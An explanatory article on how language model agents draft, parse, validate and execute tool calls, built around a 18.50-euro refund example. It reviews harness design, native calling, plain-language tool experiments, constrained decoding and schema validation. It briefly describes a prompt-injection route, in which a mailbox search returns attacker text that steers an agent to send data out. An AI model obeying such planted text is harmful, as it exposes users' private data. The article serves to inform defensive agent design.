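# Drafting, Parsing and Checking Tool Calls in Language Model Agents

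## How a language model agent calls a tool

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effects of its actions and adapts to them. The model itself can only generate text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it cannot act without tools. Tools are functions that the model can request by name and the program around it runs, for example to look up an order, send an email or refund a customer.

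A mistaken tool call can cost money or expose private data. One way to guard against this is to split each call into four steps: the model drafts the call in plain language, a parser turns the draft into a form that a program can run, a checker inspects the result, and the program runs it only after that inspection. The interfaces that the large AI companies sell work differently, though they share some parts with this design.

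### Tools and schemas

A tool can be almost any function. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, gives examples of tools that get today's weather, look up a customer's account and refund a lost order. The model never has access to the tool's code. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude models receive only the developer's schema and the tool's results.

A schema is the machine-readable description of a tool: its name, its arguments and their types. Developers usually write it in JSON, a text format that puts named values inside braces. A schema for a shop's refund tool could look like this:

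```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back to the customer for one order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "Refund in euros" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The tool requires two arguments and accepts no others. Programs can check the types mechanically. The descriptions are written for the model and matter more than they appear to, because the type "number" allows any number and only the words "in euros" specify the unit in this schema.

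OpenAI suggests testing a function definition by asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the text that the model gets. If the intern would have questions, the answers belong in the prompt. The definitions also take up space in the prompt, because OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and bills them as input. The company advises offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft suggestion.

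A structured call gives the tool's name and a value for each argument in the tool's schema, usually in JSON, so a program can run it without interpreting any prose. OpenAI's optional strict mode makes the arguments reliably fit the schema by using constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format.

### The harness

The harness is everything in the agent other than the model. It is the program that sends prompts to the model, receives its calls, runs the tools and returns the results. Van Duijn and colleagues write agentic LLM = LLM + harness, where LLM stands for large language model.

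Harnesses vary greatly in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven, most of them built for agents that write software. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, a command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools, each with typed arguments. The paper divides each harness into the same seven subsystems. One of these, safety and permissions, determines which calls run, which need approval first and which are forbidden. In Mini-SWE-Agent, this subsystem consists of limits on cost and the number of steps. In OpenAI's Codex, it includes written policy rules, a language model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which confines the calls that run to a restricted part of the computer.

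*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the harness less authority. It assigns all reasoning to the model and all execution to the harness, which "does not second-guess model outputs". This divides the engineering neatly, but taken literally, it would stop a harness from refusing a bad call. Codex's rules and reviewer exist to refuse such calls.

The word "harness" causes confusion because it can mean either an agent harness, which wraps a model so that it can act, or an evaluation harness, which wraps a finished agent to run it through test tasks. A framework is a library of code that developers use to build agents.

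### One native call, message by message

In native tool calling, the model emits the structured call itself through the provider's built-in interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows the messages for a question about the weather in San Francisco.

The harness first sends the model a request containing the user's question and the schemas of the available tools. In a weather example, the response's stop_reason field is tool_use, and its content has two blocks: a sentence saying the model will check the weather, and the structured call. The call contains a unique id, the tool name get_weather, and an input object that sets the location to San Francisco, CA and the unit to celsius.

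So far the model has only described a call. The harness extracts the name and the input, runs its own get_weather function and gets "15 degrees". It then sends a second request with the original messages, the model's response, and finally a result block containing "15 degrees" and the id of the call. The model generates either an answer for the user or another call. The harness repeats this as long as stop_reason is tool_use. The ids match each result to its call, since one response can contain several calls.

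The harness also reports failures in result blocks. If the weather service is down, the harness returns the error text and marks the result as an error. If the model left out the location, the harness can return a message naming the missing argument, and Claude will typically retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

OpenAI and Google describe the same sequence as Anthropic, which OpenAI divides into five steps and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* into four. Anthropic labels the values passed to the tool "input", while OpenAI uses "arguments" and Google uses "args". All three agree that the model does not execute the call itself. Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own", and Google tells developers that execution is their responsibility. Prakash (2025), an engineer at Thoughtworks, explains in *Function calling using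 LLMs* that the model creates a data structure describing the call and a separate program executes it.

The model only proposes a tool call, and the harness decides whether to execute it. Before executing a call, the harness can log it, change it, hold it for a person to review, or discard it. The call changes nothing outside the harness until the harness executes it, so any check meant to prevent harm has to happen before then.

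Anthropic runs web searches, web page fetches and some code execution on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives the record of the call only after the tool has run. A developer who wants to inspect every call before it runs needs tools that run in their own harness.

### Which of the four steps native calling merges

Early agents had no built-in interface for calling tools. In Yao, Zhao and colleagues' *ReAct* (2022), the model wrote its actions as text in a fixed pattern, such as search[entity]. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes how the surrounding program then searched the output for tools that matched the pattern. Built-in calling arrived in June 2023, when OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to detect when a function was needed and to answer with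 JSON that fitted the function.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard that lets outside services publish their tools to any harness. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the harness sends one kind of message to list a service's tools and another to call one, while the model still only selects the tool.

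Set against the four steps, native tool calling looks like this:

| Step | In a pipeline that splits the call | In native tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The model states the call in plain language | Merged with parsing |
| Parse | A parser, either code or a model, turns the draft into a structured call | The model emits the structured call directly |
| Inspect | A rule, a second model or a person gives a verdict: allow, ask a person, or deny | Possible, but the developer has to add it |
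| Execute | The harness runs the tool and returns the result | The same |

A native call has no drafting or parsing step, although two of its features resemble them. In Anthropic's weather example, the sentence before the call is not a draft, because nothing uses it to produce the call, which would be the same without it. OpenAI's sample code "parses" the arguments only by decoding JSON text into values that a program can handle. The kind of parser described in the table has a harder task, because it must work out which tool and values a plain sentence refers to.

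The providers' examples do little to inspect a call before running it. OpenAI's sample program checks that the name of the requested function is get_horoscope, decodes the arguments and runs the function. Google's sample checks the name in the same way before it changes the brightness of a lamp. That is enough for a horoscope or a lamp, but a developer who copied the pattern for refunds would have an agent that pays out whatever amount the model wrote.

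Anthropic argues against separating the draft from the parse. It advises that if developers are writing a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) to extract a decision from the model's output, that decision should have been a tool call. This is a fair objection to ReAct-style pattern matching, where a stray bracket can make the parser miss the action. The objection is weaker when the parser is a language model that can read an ordinary sentence. In a third arrangement, programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools as functions.

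### Reads and writes

The consequences of a wrong call depend on whether the tool reads or writes. A read fetches information, such as a weather report or the status of an order, and changes nothing, so the agent can usually read again after a mistake. A write changes something outside the model, such as a customer record or a bank balance. A mistaken write remains in effect until somebody undoes it, and some writes, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* makes the same distinction between "fetching data" and "taking action".

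MCP lets services label their tools along these lines. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team explains the four labels: whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. By default, a harness should assume that an unlabeled tool writes, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and reaches outside systems. But the labels are only hints, and nothing enforces them. Many services ship none, and a dishonest service can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files, so the team tells developers to rely on deterministic controls for guarantees.

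The label about repeated calls matters a great deal for payments. If a refund call ends in a network error, the harness may have no record of whether the money moved before the connection failed. Repeating a request for a weather report is harmless, but a second refund call can pay the customer twice unless the payment system detects the repeat.

Tools that only read data can also be unsafe. A mailbox search changes nothing, but it can return a message that an attacker wrote to steer the model. If the agent also has a tool that sends data out, the attacker may obtain whatever the agent can read. The MCP team concludes that a tool's risk depends on which other tools are available in the same session. Still, the distinction between reads and writes is a sensible first guide to which calls are worth checking. Prakash recommends starting with low-risk operations and extending to critical ones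 as the safeguards mature. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI advised developers to get the user's approval before an agent sends an email, posts online or makes a purchase.

### The running example: a refund of 18.50 euros

An online shop has charged a customer twice for order 4471, and its support agent must refund the duplicate charge of 18.50 euros. The agent has the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount), which uses the schema shown earlier and takes the amount in euros. The call is a write, and the refund is difficult to reverse.

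OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already has, which makes the task easier. If the customer had picked the order from a menu, the code could supply the order number to the refund function. Here the customer has described the problem in a chat, so the model has to provide both the order number and the amount.

In a pipeline that splits the call, the model first writes a draft:

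> Refund the duplicate charge of 18.50 euros on order 4471.

The correct structured call is:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "4471",
    "amount": 18.50
  }
}
```

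## Writing the tool call in plain language first

A draft is a plain-language statement of a tool call that a parser turns into the structured call. In the refund example, the sentence about order 4471 is a draft if a parser builds the issue_refund call from it, but only a comment if the model writes the structured call itself.

A developer can test whether a text is a draft or a comment by editing it. If someone changes 18.50 to 8.50 in a draft before the parser reads it, the shop refunds 8.50 euros. If they make the same edit to a comment beside a native call, the customer still gets 18.50 euros, because the harness runs the call and ignores the comment. Someone who approves the text has therefore in effect approved the call only if the text is a draft and the parser copies it faithfully.

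### Texts that resemble a draft

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. No parser processes this text, although it comes before the call and often names the tool, as a draft would. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* describes the thinking and the structured call as separate blocks of one response, and the harness runs only the call. Anthropic returns a summary of the thinking, so the developer doesn't see all of it.

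A native call can also come without any text before it. According to Anthropic, when a developer forces a tool call on a Claude model that allows it, the model skips thinking and starts its response with the call. Under the older rules in Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the model also wrote no visible text before a forced call, even if the prompt asked for some.

Any reasoning before a native call can influence it, because a model generates each token from all the text before it, but how much it does so is less clear. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would call a tool. The classifier was highly accurate even before the model had generated any reasoning. They then altered the activations to push the models towards or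 away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push. Altering the activations in an unrelated direction reversed none.

The reasoning often adapted to the altered decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it couldn't play music and told the user so. With the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Larger models may behave differently, but the result suggests that a model's reasoning may not reliably explain why it made a call. A draft may be no more reliable as an explanation, but it doesn't need to be, because the parser uses only the request in the draft.

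Models write the explanations beside a native call for people to read. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* calls them tool preambles, which are messages in which the model restates the user's goal, outlines a plan and reports progress while it calls tools. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce them, and the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still treats them as important for work with many tools. Preambles make a long task easier to follow, but the model can write a refund of 18.50 euros in the preamble and 185.0 in the call, and the harness will pay 185 euros.

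A plan covers several tool calls, while a draft covers only one. A plan for the refund might be to look up the order, confirm the duplicate charge, refund it and email the customer. A plan needn't be in plain language. *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system for early drug discovery whose planning model produces an ordered list of tool calls in JSON, with their arguments. Before running the list, the system checks that the tools exist, that the arguments fit their schemas and that each step comes after the steps it depends on. Those calls are structured from the start, so there is nothing to draft. A plan in words would become a series of drafts only if a parser turned each line into a call.

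### Natural Language Tools: a yes or no for every tool

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, replaced the structured call with a checklist. A model called the selector receives a prompt with five parts: its role in the conversation, the purpose of the selection, a list of tools with a description of when each applies, a description of the output format, and an example of the output. The selector first writes a short thought. It then lists every tool, including the ones it doesn't want, with YES or NO after each name. For the shop in the running example, its output could look like this:

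```text
Thinking: The customer paid twice for one order and wants the extra payment back.
Order lookup – NO
Issue refund – YES
Talk to a human – NO
Assessment finished.
```

The parser is a few lines of ordinary code that searches the output for each tool's name and reads the word that follows. The system runs every tool marked YES and sends the results to a response model, which is separate from the selector and only writes the reply to the customer.

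The checklist counts as a draft because the parser works only from it, but it contains very little detail. "Issue refund – YES" omits the order number and the amount, and an error in either could send money to the wrong place. Text matching is enough here only because each tool has two possible answers.

Johnson and colleagues compared this method with native tool calling on 10 models. They wrote 16 customer messages for a fictional music venue with seven tools, and another 16 for a mental health service with eight. Some messages required no tool, some one and some several. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the expected set of tools. They ran each message five times under each method with the original prompts, and again with reworded ones, for 640 trials per model and 6,400 in all.

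Average accuracy rose 18.4 percentage points, from 69.1% with native calling to 87.5% with the checklist. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gained 26.1 points. Closed models, which started with higher accuracy, gained 10.6 points. The overall gain was 21.2 points with the original prompts and 15.4 with the reworded ones.

The paper's text reports a gain of 12.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a summary table gives 0.08, or 8 points. The text is right, because the detailed results list 82.81% for native calling and 95.00% for the checklist, a difference of 12.19 points.

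The checklist also reduced total tokens by 31.4%. Average input fell by 47.4%, from 1,070 tokens to 563, because the selector's prompt needs no JSON schemas. Average output rose by 37.9%, from 248 to 342, because the selector has to mention every tool each time. The input reduction is probably larger than it would be in most products, because the native calling prompts described every tool twice, once in the system prompt and once in the schemas.

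### Why plain language may not explain the gain

The most important limit is that none of the tools took arguments. The experiment measured whether a model can pick the right tools from a short list, but the refund agent also has to copy an order number and an amount correctly. Each trial was also a single message with no history, and the 6,400 trials used only 32 different messages.

The checklist differed from native calling in more than format, because it made the model consider each tool in turn, whereas a native call names only the tools the model selects. Johnson and colleagues list this among their possible explanations, and they found that messages needing several tools failed more often with native calling. Requiring a yes or no for every tool could help in any format. The experiment didn't include the obvious comparison, a JSON checklist with true or false for every tool.

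The instructions also differed in a way that probably favoured the checklist. The selector had to look for topics that the customer had brought up or that were relevant, while the prompts for native calling limited function calls to topics that were "clearly mentioned" or, in the reworded version, "clearly evident". In one example, a customer complains that lawn seating sounds expensive and wishes it cost less, but never mentions a discount. The expected answer is the discounts tool, which the selector should choose because it is relevant, but a model limited to clear mentions has good reason to leave it out.

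One of the four prompts for native calling also mistakenly describes the tool for recalling the previous conversation as a tool for questions about the website. This probably mattered little, because native accuracy was slightly higher with the reworded prompts, which include the faulty one, than with the originals.

Johnson and colleagues also credit the separation of choosing a tool from replying to the customer. Their experiment can't support that, because under both methods the model wrote its thoughts, then chose tools, and never wrote a reply. A separate response model may still be a good idea.

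The average also depends heavily on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI that went from 39.7% to 90.0%. The other nine models gained an average of 14.8 points. Kimi K2's low native score may have had little to do with the model itself. Johnson and colleagues ran it through an outside host, and hosts need their own code to format the prompt and extract the calls from the output.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly that code can fail. vLLM is an open-source program for running models. When an engineer first ran a version of Kimi K2 on it, vLLM recovered only 218 valid calls out of more than 1,200 expected. The prompt template left out the marker that tells the model to begin its turn, and a strict parser discarded some usable calls because their ids had the wrong form. After fixes to the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Moonshot AI's own service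 had no schema errors on the same benchmark. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between its own service and outside hosts are widespread. None of this proves that the host in Johnson and colleagues' experiment had such a fault, but a score of 39.7% is a reason to suspect one.

### The replication

Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment in January and February 2026 with 14 models and 8,560 trials. They reused the messages and tool descriptions, reconstructed the prompts from the paper and wrote their own test program. The checklist scored 62.3%, compared with 47.4% for native calling, and used 25.2% fewer tokens. They conclude that for production systems the choice is "not a close contest".

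The checklist's average gain over native calling shrinks to 8.5 points (64.6% against 56.1%) if two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL, are left out. These two produced 627 of the 755 errors recorded with native calling. The researchers scored both at 0% for native calling because they gave no accuracy credit to any condition in which at least 70 of 80 trials failed. That rule is sensible, since a model that fails 76 times and gets the other four right shouldn't score 100%. But Mistral 7B has no native tool calling, so its zero reflects a missing feature.

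The reliability gain that Somma and colleagues report also shrinks without those two models, from 93% fewer errors with the checklist (51 against 755) to 60% fewer (51 against 128). They write that the checklist keeps a lower error rate even for GPT-5, where accuracy is about equal, but their table lists no errors for GPT-5 under either method. The remaining errors came almost entirely from three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B and the two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

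Seven models have scores for both methods in both experiments, and the two experiments' results often disagree. Each cell below gives accuracy with native calling, then with the checklist.

| Model | Johnson and colleagues | Gain (points) | Somma and colleagues | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 94.1% | +8.8 | 18.8% → 61.9% | +43.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.4% → 94.7% | +16.3 | 69.7% → 90.0% | +20.3 |
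| GPT-5 nano | 71.6% → 82.5% | +10.9 | 59.4% → 79.1% | +19.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.2% → 87.2% | +15.0 | 79.5% → 85.0% | +5.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% → 92.2% | +6.3 | 80.3% → 81.9% | +1.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 39.7% → 90.0% | +50.3 | 67.8% → 67.2% | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.8% → 95.0% | +12.2 | 82.1% → 48.3% | −33.7 |

Across these seven, the average gain falls from about 17 points to 8. Kimi K2's gain of 50 points disappears because its native score is much higher the second time, which fits the suspicion about its first host. Claude Sonnet 4's native score instead drops from 85.3% to 18.8%, although the test recorded no errors for it. Somma and colleagues suggest that the connection between the model and their platform may be at fault, which is plausible. If so, the largest gain in their study has little to do with plain language. Gemini 2.5 Pro has data for only six of the eight conditions, but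 its fall from 95.0% to 48.3% on the checklist is too large for the missing two to explain.

Somma and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much training each model has had in native calling. Models with little of it gain the most from the checklist, while models with a lot of it, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gain little or score lower. This may well be right, and it fits the larger gains of open-weight models in the first experiment. But the scores for Claude and Kimi K2 changed so much between two nearly identical tests that the differences between models are weak evidence.

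The replication shares the original's main limits. Its tools take no arguments, each trial is a single message, and the plain format is still combined with the checklist. Neither experiment included a model released after 2025. The firmest result is that a checklist lets models without native tool calling use tools at all. Mistral 7B reached 39.4% that way. DeepSeek R1, which had no built-in tool calling when Johnson and colleagues tested it, scored 94.1% in their experiment and 55.0% in the replication.

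### Factored Agents: the whole request in words

The draft of a refund call needs to include the call's arguments. *Factored Agents* (Roth, Hidey and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built at Google whose drafts include arguments. A large model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, plans what to do and writes one call at a time as an English paragraph. The parser, a much smaller model trained on the agent's tools, turns the paragraph into JSON.

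The prompt tells GPT-4o to begin the paragraph with the label natural_language_tool_call, to give the exact name of the tool and all the arguments with their values, and to write no code or JSON. For the refund, it might write:

> natural_language_tool_call I will use the issue_refund tool to pay back 18.50 euros on order 4471.

From this paragraph the small model has to produce the correct issue_refund call, which the harness then runs.

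Roth and colleagues wanted to prevent malformed, missing and invented fields in structured calls. They argue that a model which memorises tool formats gets worse at adapting to new information in its prompt, so separate models should handle the two jobs. They tested two of their small models before and after training on tool calls, and the results support this argument only partially at best. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse at school mathematics problems, but not clearly worse at a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no change on either.

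To train the parsers, the researchers had another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, generate pairs of drafts and calls from the tool schemas. Given an invented customer, Gemini wrote code to set up a situation, such as a set of dates. It then wrote a conversation to fit, a plain-language request and finally the JSON call. The researchers kept an example only if Gemini judged the JSON faithful to both the conversation and the request. This left 11,241 examples covering 30 tools, 16 for retail and 14 for an airline.

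During training, the parser received the conversation as well as the request, which weakens the link between the draft and the call. If the draft left out the order number, the parser could take it from the conversation. Even if the draft included the number, the parser could use a different one from the conversation. For the draft to determine the call completely, a developer has to give the parser only the draft and the schemas.

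### Factored Agents on retail and airline tasks

Roth and colleagues tested the design on *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's written policies and uses tools to change orders or bookings. They report the share of tasks the agent completes on one attempt and the share it would complete on all of four attempts. The second figure is always lower because agents often fail tasks they have solved before.

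The baseline was GPT-4o without a separate parser. Its prompt told it to write the call as JSON, after the label json_tool_call.

| Parser | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all four | Airline, one attempt | Airline, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o writes JSON) | 37% | 14% | 29% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 41% | 16% | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 45% | 23% | 25% | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 21% | 31% | 16% |
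| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 39% | 21% | 31% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 44% | 20% | 26% | 10% |

All five parsers beat the baseline on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, three of the five did worse than the baseline on one attempt, including Gemma 3 4B, the best parser for retail. The other two did better by two percentage points. The airline set is small. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used 50 of its tasks, and at that size two points is one task. The retail gains are more convincing, especially on four attempts, but the airline results give no reason to expect an improvement in general. Parser size doesn't predict the scores.

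Prompted JSON is also a weak baseline, because the model wrote the call as ordinary text, without the provider's built-in interface and the training behind it. In *τ-bench*, GPT-4o with native tool calling completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks on one attempt, more than any configuration in the table. Princeton's *TAU-bench Retail* lists a similar 62.6% for a later version of GPT-4o. The test conditions weren't identical, but the retail gap is large. Native calling scored about 24 points above prompted JSON, while the best parser gained 8.

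Roth and colleagues considered native calling as a baseline but decided against it, because it includes other optimisations that developers could add to their design too. This is reasonable for comparing two prompting methods. For a developer who already has native calling, the available scores favour keeping it, but they are old. By August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54.0% of the airline tasks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, far above every GPT-4o result here, and nobody has published a Factored Agents score with a planner of that strength.

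Even compared with prompted JSON, it's unclear what produced the retail gains, because the new design added both a plain-language draft and a parser trained on thousands of examples of the same tools. The training could account for the whole improvement. To find out, the researchers would have needed to test a version in which GPT-4o wrote the draft and a model without that training parsed it. They would also have needed to count malformed, missing and invented fields, the errors that the design is meant to prevent. They report only whether the agent completed each task, so a failed refund could come from a bad plan, a wrong amount in the draft or a mistake by the parser.

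## Turning the draft into a structured call

The parser has to turn the draft "Refund the duplicate charge of 18.50 euros on order 4471" into the correct issue_refund call. Ordinary code can do this if the draft always has the same format. A second language model can handle almost any wording, and constrained decoding can force that model's output to fit the schema. None of these methods guarantees that the values are right.

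### Matching fixed phrases

Code can read a draft with a regular expression such as this one:

```text
Refund .* of ([0-9]+\.[0-9]{2}) euros on order ([0-9]+)
```

The parentheses capture the amount and the order number, which the code copies into the call. The same draft always produces the same call, and the parser can't add a value that isn't in the draft because it only copies characters. But it finds no match in "Give back 18.50 euros for order 4471", so the harness has to prompt the model for a new draft.

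That failure is visible, but a looser parser, which searches free text for telltale phrases, can pick the wrong action without any sign of an error. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured this with language models playing poker. The models reasoned in text, wrote a labelled decision (fold, check, call or raise) and then gave their action in JSON. One parser searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last match. The decision it extracted contradicted the JSON action in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the decision was read from the labelled line instead, the figures were 0.7% and 1.8%.

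Most of the apparent contradictions were therefore parsing errors. A player who reasons "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two actions, and the last one mentioned isn't always the one chosen. The phrase parser also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses. If code will read the draft, the prompt should require a fixed label and one request per draft.

### A second model as the parser

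A language model can parse "Give back 18.50 euros for order 4471" without a new pattern when its prompt contains the draft and the schemas. The small parsers in Factored Agents were trained on the agent's own tools, but a general model can attempt the job from the prompt alone. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested a similar arrangement, in which a model answers in free text and then, in response to a second request, rewrites the answer in the required format. Their tasks were mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, so the results are better evidence of how formats affect accuracy than of how well the arrangement works for tool calls.

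As in native tool calling, the model can leave out a brace, rename an argument or change a number, and the method itself does not prevent these errors.

### Masking tokens

Constrained decoding prevents the errors of format. At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the decoder sets the logit of every token that would break the format to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Lee and colleagues write the result as:

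p_GCD(x_t | x_<t, G) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) · 1[x_t valid under G]

Here x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text so far, and G is the grammar, a formal description of the format. Software can derive G from a schema. The last term is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 otherwise. The ∝ means that the decoder rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the parser has already written `"amount":` and only three tokens could come next. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

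| Next token | Before masking | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quotation mark, which opens the text "18.50 euros" | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| 185, the start of 1850 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 |
| 18, the start of 18.50 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40 |

The amount will now be a number, as the schema requires. But the wrong number is still one and a half times as likely as the right one, as it was before masking. A decoder that always picks the most probable token will write 185 and probably go on to 1850. Without the mask, it would have written "18.50 euros", which has the right amount but the wrong type, so validation would have rejected it. In this example, masking replaces an easily detected type error with a wrong amount that passes the type check.

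Masking also checks only the next token. It removes tokens that would immediately break the format, regardless of how likely the model would be to write the rest of the output. The final output can therefore be one that the model would rarely have chosen among all valid outputs. Some methods instead target the probability of the whole output, but they only approximate exact sampling, which is intractable.

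### Keeping masks fast when the tools change

The decoder needs a new mask for every token, and checking the whole vocabulary each time would slow generation badly. XGrammar, an open-source program for constrained decoding, avoids most of this work by computing masks in advance for every position in the grammar. This suits a fixed format, but an agent's tools may change from one request to the next. The format also changes within a response depending on which tool the model calls. For example, the grammar has to allow an order number and an amount after issue_refund, but a query after a search tool.

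*XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) redesigned the program for these cases. A component called TagDispatch lets the model write freely and scans its output for the tags that open a tool call. When a tag names a tool, the decoder switches to the grammar for that tool's arguments, and it returns to free text once the call is complete.

A second component, the cross-grammar cache, stores masks for parts of a grammar so that a new list of tools can reuse them. In one test, each of 100 requests drew 100 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No complete grammar repeated, but 79.9% of the parts were reusable. With 10 tools per request, this fell to 25.2%.

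XGrammar-2 also computes many masks only when generation reaches the position that needs them, which saves work on tools the model never calls. Finally, it compresses repetition, since a schema that allows up to 1,000 characters of text would otherwise produce a long series of nearly identical positions.

On a set of tool-calling conversations, XGrammar-2 prepared its grammars in about 10 milliseconds, compared with more than 1,000 for XGrammar. In complete runs with four small models, it was about seven times as fast as XGrammar and came within 6% of the speed of unconstrained generation. The new techniques move some of the work to a later stage. On a separate collection of about 11,000 JSON schemas, they cut preparation from 4,960 milliseconds to about 5 but raised the time to produce each mask from 45 to 126 microseconds. This is worthwhile for an agent with hundreds of changing tools.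 An agent that always has the same five tools would gain much less, because it can prepare the grammar once and reuse it.

### Valid calls with wrong values

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted the argument errors of a tool-calling agent into five types. Three of them are largely matters of form: missing information, invented argument names, and values that don't match the tool's specification. Another is redundant information, such as a limit on search results that the user never asked for. The last is task deviation, where the value has an acceptable form but doesn't fit the task. For the refund tool, the main errors look like this:

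| Error | Example | Does a check against the schema catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The closing brace is missing | Yes, the JSON can't be decoded |
| Missing field | There is no amount | Yes, the schema requires one |
| Invented field | There is an extra argument, "currency" | Yes, the schema allows no others |
| Wrong type | The amount is the text "18.50 euros" | Yes, the schema requires a number |
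| Wrong value | The amount is 1850 | No |

The last row can come about quite naturally. Some payment services take amounts in cents, so a parser that has seen many such calls may convert 18.50 euros to 1850:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "4471",
    "amount": 1850
  }
}
```

The draft was correct, the JSON is well formed, both arguments are present and 1850 is a number. But issue_refund takes euros, so the customer would get 1,850 euros instead of 18.50.

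A type check does not cover the schema's descriptions, the only place where the unit appears. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes a decoder that enforces argument names and types, even inside nested lists and objects. The paper leaves extracting constraints from written descriptions to future research. A developer could write a rule about refund amounts by hand, but 1850 is valid under the schema alone.

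Two experiments show that calls with a valid format are often incorrect. Both used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares a model's calls with the expected ones. With XGrammar-2, all calls from four Llama models fitted their schemas, but the share of correct results ranged from 32.8% for the smallest model to 86.4% for the largest. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied constrained decoding to Qwen3-8B and raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, already produced valid calls every time, and their accuracy of about 55% didn't change.

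The experiments disagree about Llama 3.1 8B. In Li and colleagues' test, only 67.0% of its output fitted the schema without constraints, and masking raised its accuracy from 59.5% to 80.9%. The experiments used different software and different parts of the benchmark, and the prompt may matter too. In the same test, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B produced valid output only 51.9% of the time without constraints, which is hard to explain by a lack of ability. Masking can help a great deal, but mainly where the setup produces many malformed calls.

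### Validation and retries

Schema validation checks a finished call against the rules that masking enforces during generation. Developers need it whenever the parser runs without constraints, and it adds little overhead as a safeguard when the parser is constrained. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) uses a typical set of checks, confirming that the tool exists, that the argument names match the schema, that no required arguments are missing, and that the values have the right types. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) records unparseable output separately from calls with missing, mistyped or extra fields, which is useful because the two failures need different error messages.

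A validator can also repair a call itself, though this is risky. *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC* (2026) describes one that drops undeclared arguments, empty values and values outside a permitted list. It never makes up a value, but deleting one can change what a call means. If the parser wrote a refund call with an amount of 20 and an undeclared currency of "USD", dropping the currency would leave a valid refund of 20 euros. For a write, rejecting the call is safer.

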